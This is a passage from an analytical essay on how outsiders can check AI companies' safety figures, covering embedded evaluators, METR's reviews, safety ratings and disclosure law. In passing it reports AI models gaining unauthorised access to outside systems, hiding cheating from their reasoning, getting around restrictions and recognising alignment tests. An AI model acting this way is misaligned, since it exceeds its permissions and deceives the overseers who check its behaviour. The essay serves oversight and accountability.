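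Promises without dates or definitions are also easy to keep in a way that defeats their purpose. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google repeated earlier commitments to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally contains this information. Google said the model had undergone testing before release. It published a card later that month, which an AI governance expert criticised as meagre. The promise had no deadline, although people deciding whether to use a model need the information at launch.

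OpenAI avoided publishing a safety report for GPT-4.1 by saying it was "not a frontier model", because the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks, Fortune reported. At the same time, OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Both statements can be true, but a rule that covers only a company's best model exempts every other release, however capable. Anthropic's revisions to its threshold for automated research raise a related concern, since a company can avoid crossing a threshold by changing it.

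### Making the measures harder to game

An imperfect measure is usually better than none, as long as people know its limits. The injury rate at Texas City did harm because managers took it as reassurance about a hazard it didn't cover, and they might have been more careful with no figure at all. But without figures, a board has to rely on the confidence of managers, who can mislead it at least as easily. Most of the failures described here came to light because somebody measured something else. Google found the hidden hacks by counting them, and Ren and colleagues used correlations to expose safetywashing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* notes that several of the most-cited agent benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent checks, and it treats this as a sign that the field is maturing.

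Pairing measures is the cheapest remedy. Each figure gets a partner that should get worse, or fail to improve, if someone games the first.

| Measure | Partner | What a mismatch reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | A model that refuses nearly everything |
| Cheating mentioned in a model's reasoning | Cheating found in its finished work | A model that has stopped mentioning it |
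| Serious incidents | Near misses reported by staff | Staff who have stopped reporting |
| Score on a safety test | Capability score | Safety gains that come from capability alone |
| Injury rate | Loss-of-control events, and how quickly crews respond | A major hazard that the injury rate misses |

The last pair follows the CSB's advice to the oil industry. CSB (2012) contrasted injury rates with indicators such as leaks of oil and gas, overdue safety repairs and the response to "kicks", the surges in a well that can precede a blowout. An AI developer could similarly track how quickly staff respond when an agent gets around a restriction, and how many known flaws in its safeguards remain unfixed past their deadline. Staff could game these too, for example by closing a case before fixing the flaw, but anyone hiding a problem would have to falsify several figures consistently.

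A company should decide in advance what counts as an incident, which runs go into the total, what period each report covers and which earlier result is the baseline, so that readers can see when a comparison has shifted. Models and products change, so it will sometimes have good reason to change a definition. It can then publish results under both the old and new definitions for at least a year. If the rate is 8 per million under the old definition and 3 per million under the new one, readers will know that the difference comes from the definition and not from better behaviour. Yu and colleagues also recommend stating what a test leaves out, which only 34 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed did explicitly.

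Evaluators can check for training on the test by keeping some questions from the developer and comparing the model's results on them with its results on public questions of the same kind and difficulty. If a model passes 95 percent of 400 public questions but only 80 percent of 400 private ones, the gap is far too large to be chance, and the developer has probably tuned the model to the public set, intentionally or not. If the scores were 90 and 87 percent, the difference could easily be due to chance.

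When test questions are secret, outsiders can't find mistakes in them, and the corrections to public benchmarks show how common such mistakes are. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing a quarter of the questions each year and replacing them with new ones. The published questions let critics judge the quality of the test, and the new ones prevent developers from slowly learning its contents through repeated scores. A model may still detect that an unfamiliar question is a test, so some of the undisclosed tests should consist of work that the developer's own agents do every day.

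## Checking a company's figures from outside

Only people with access to a developer's systems can compare its tests with the work its agents do every day. Anyone else checking a safety figure has to rely on someone who has that access and is free to publish bad news.

An evaluator's request for records can lead a company to correct a figure. Anthropic first counted three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the original search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed such signs and found no other case as serious.

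Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of 1 in 120 million. The earlier rate, 1 in 47,000, was more than 2,500 times higher. The rate fell even though Anthropic had found one more incident, because most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

Anthropic's August Risk Report rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, but it redacted nothing. After the company commented, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

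According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the report's method but affirmed that the risk was low. This provides only limited support, because someone who reads only the report can find gaps in its argument but can't tell whether the company summarized its records accurately.

An evaluator's agreement with a company's conclusion is stronger evidence if the evaluator was likely to notice a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the conclusion has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and that evaluators object to 5 percent of correct conclusions. An evaluator who reads only the report might spot 40 percent of wrong conclusions, so their agreement would lower the chance of error to 14 percent. An evaluator who also sees the records might spot 80 percent, so their agreement would lower it to 5 percent.

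The veto made no difference to this review, but it affects what readers can infer from a set of published reviews. If evaluators write ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and the company blocks two of the unfavourable ones, readers see eight reviews, only one of them unfavourable.

METR's earlier reviews show that a company can reach a reasonable conclusion with a poor argument. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse to show much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other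 evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on sabotage, with access to an unredacted copy and other materials. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, since models may recognise them. Anthropic had also shared unredacted drafts and further materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Reviewers therefore had less access in October 2026 than for these earlier reviews, even though the models had become more capable.

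A review with much deeper access followed in November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although Anthropic had said in August that they had not. Anthropic's stricter promises apply once the threshold is crossed, so this disagreement affected what the company had to do.

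### Evaluators inside the companies

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final model could not have caught it. Some dangers also depend on the company's monitors and procedures, which evaluators cannot examine by querying a model. Apollo, an evaluation group, was preparing to do embedded work itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack supports it.

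The older contracts also gave companies control over what evaluators published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company reviewed and approved evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Sample contract terms treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. As late as June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

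Anthropic offered better terms on October 15, five days before METR published the lightweight review under the old ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members also got company equipment and desks. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), said their access to internal tools is nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stressed that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights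 to publish.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors' own announcements describe their terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the agreements at length.

| Evaluator and company | Scope | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with broad access to internal tools | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
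| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Independent, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of internal alignment tests; six weeks from early December | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
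| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings as the work proceeds, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

METR had also recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and the two have provisionally agreed on another such test.

These terms are narrower than those Sam Altman promised in September, when he said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved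 list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, a rule that may deter staff with something embarrassing to report.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. Apollo can publish information from such conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers so.

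The more important restriction on Transluce is that it can't write publicly about internal models. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst dangers arise before release, when models are still internal. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The public would have to judge those findings by what the committee did.

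Evaluators have started to report the limits on their access. Transluce will list what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, and will describe its working conditions using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

METR used such a right in November, after Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in its assessment of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers go faster, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the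 text. Readers can give the pilot's reasoning more weight because they can see most of what it relied on.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Critics say METR doesn't meet a stricter version of those criteria.

Bass (2026) argues in a post on X that the evaluator METR depends on Anthropic's success through its funders. He says the foundation Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and finances much of the network of organisations that support METR, so METR's prospects would collapse if the stock did. Bass concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but this overstates the link he describes, since the foundation would be spending its own money and not Anthropic's. His figures also come from a single critic's account. METR's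 funding is still a fair thing to ask about, because even an indirect link could make an evaluator reluctant to publish something that would badly damage the company.

Personal ties are better documented, because METR disclosed them. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under accountants' independence standards.

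METR's record is the best reply to both objections. METR reported that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, and later that the company might have crossed a threshold it said it hadn't. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish those criticisms. But the record doesn't show what METR decided not to pursue, and an evaluator can be frank about methods but too ready to accept a reassuring conclusion. Every METR review described here faulted something and still agreed that the risk was low or very low.

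Few people outside AI companies are able to assess frontier models, and many of them have worked with people inside the companies. Requiring evaluators to have no such ties might leave nobody qualified today, so a board could instead use several evaluators with different ties. Transluce has accepted no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond the cost of computing and workspace. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors regardless of their results, but an assessor who hopes for another contract may still hesitate to upset the company. Goodfire has a more direct conflict. The Information reported, as Mowshowitz noted, that OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

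SE Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it chooses, a problem that no change of funding would solve. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. Financial auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit, yet a listed company must have an auditor, and regulators inspect the auditors' work. Until similar rules exist for AI, a sudden end to an evaluator's access should worry trustees as much as an unfavourable report.

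### Published ratings

People with no access to a company can compare it with others using published ratings. Three are well known, and they measure different things.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. Its December 2025 edition used 35 indicators to grade eight companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute gathers public evidence and sends each company a survey. Outside experts then grade the companies from A to F in each area, and the institute averages the grades. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI that outperforms people.

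On the usual scale, where a B is worth 3 points and an F is worth 0, a company with five Bs and one F would average 2.5, between a C+ and a B−.

The survey relies on companies to describe themselves. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the evaluators that had tested its o3 model and said that it had the final say over what appeared in its own safety reports. Of the other two respondents, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, one reported no outside testing for dangerous capabilities before release, and the other answered "yes" but declined to name the testers. Graders can check OpenAI's answer with the evaluators it named, but they have to take the "yes" on trust.

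SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk, mainly by reading their frontier safety policies. Its criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored twelve policies on 65 criteria. The totals ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept.

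Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators of what companies disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in December 2025, though the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies. IBM came first in 2025 with 95.

| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Stanford index, December 2025 |
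| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% | 35 |
| Google | C | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | D | 22% | 31 |
| xAI | D | 18% | 14 |

Anthropic ranks first or ties for first in every column, but the ratings differ on the next two companies. OpenAI scores far higher than Google on written risk management but lower on disclosure. Meta scores slightly higher than Google in SaferAI's rating and lower in the other two. These results are compatible because a company can publish a great deal about a model while committing itself to very little.

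The Stanford index is designed to reward disclosure, so a company that published a cheating rate of 50 percent would deserve as much credit for transparency as one that published 1 percent. SaferAI rewards written commitments, which a company can improve without changing what its staff do. The AI Safety Index comes closest to measuring safety because one of its six areas includes model test results, but much of its evidence also comes from documents.

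All these scores predate the discovery of the gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards, the company's decision to replace its commitment to pause, and the attack on Hugging Face. An investor can use the ratings to find practices that a company lacks and its rivals have, but a difference of a few points is very weak evidence of whose models are more dangerous.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

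California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also release a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and states the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models used internally. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

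SB 53 requires companies to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator but doesn't require them to use one. They may redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish if they describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

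SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law, which gives the company a reason to promise less in that framework. Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Amodei again defended the approach on grounds of flexibility. Anyone checking whether Anthropic has kept a promise should therefore first check which document contains it.

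The European Union relies more on private reports to a regulator. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter commits developers of the most capable models to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report before release. They must use independent evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. They must also report serious incidents within deadlines that depend on the harm, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The public gets summaries rather than full reports, and only where publication helps to reduce the risk.

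Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue over its latest four quarters was $35.3 billion, so 3 percent would be about $1.1 billion, roughly a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

The public gets its most thoroughly checked figures from securities law, which also protects investors. An independent auditor must examine a listed company's annual accounts. If the company publishes an adjusted margin, it must also give the closest official measure and show how it got from one to the other. No comparable rule requires a company that changes its definition of an incident to show how this year's count compares with the count under last year's definition.

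Safety claims can still lead to liability if they matter to investors. Under the main anti-fraud rule, which covers private share sales like OpenAI's as well as listed shares, investors must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Investors who buy shares offered in a prospectus can sue over a material error without proving intent. Courts are much less likely to punish a vague ideal. Ortutay recalls that Google's 2004 prospectus featured "Don't Be Evil" and that the words weren't legally binding. Anthropic's estimate of how much revenue came from customers who broke its rules is specific enough to test in court. The risk of liability makes such figures more trustworthy, but also gives lawyers a reason to recommend publishing fewer of them.

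Officials can also act on misleading claims to customers, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating whether such claims were made, among other things. Compute disclosures like those the AI Futures Project proposes would remain voluntary until a law or regulator required them.

### Who can sue over the balance

A public benefit corporation can publish accurate figures and still give the public interest too little weight. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over that failure, and on the day they file they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth, if that is less.

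At a hypothetical price of $100 a share, an investor or group of investors would need 20,000 Anthropic shares, worth $2 million, to bring a case. OpenAI is still private, so the threshold there is 2 percent of the company. At a valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion, which only a few of the largest holders could meet. The threshold will drop to $2 million when OpenAI lists its shares. Listing exposes a PBC to pressure for profit, but it also lets many more shareholders enforce its mission.

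The same right lets an investor sue claiming that the board gave up too much profit for safety, and investors usually have more to gain from that complaint. Either way, they would have to overcome the lenient standard that applies to an informed and disinterested board decision. People harmed by a model can't use this right unless they own enough shares, though they may have other claims, such as negligence. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can also hold OpenAI to the safety commitments it made to them.

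Stockholders need evidence before they sue. Delaware lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose, even if they own less than 2 percent of the stock, but since 2025 the right has mostly covered formal documents such as board minutes and the papers directors received. Stockholders can find out whether a board weighed safety objections and the expected cost of each delay if the board recorded both. They will learn much less from sparse minutes, although a court may also question how informed the directors were.

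### An order of checks

Ajeya Cotra worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A reader should therefore first check whether the company has said what it counted, and can stop there if it hasn't. This section uses Anthropic's count of four incidents as its example.

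1. Find out what the company counted, and out of how many. Anthropic counted cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, and the total it searched grew from 141,000 transcripts to 481 million.
2. Find out who looked and how well their method works. Anthropic searched its own records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Planting known incidents among them would show how many Claude misses.
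3. See what an outsider has examined. Access to transcripts lets METR check more than it could from a written summary.
4. Read the terms on which the outsider publishes, including any veto, and look for a statement about whether redactions affected the conclusions.
5. Check who pays the outsider and what other ties it has to the company.
6. Look for records that the company doesn't control. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a further incident, in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, which isn't among the four.
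7. Ask who could penalise the company if the figure were false. A count in a blog post carries less legal risk than the same count in a prospectus, so see whether the company has repeated it to investors or regulators.
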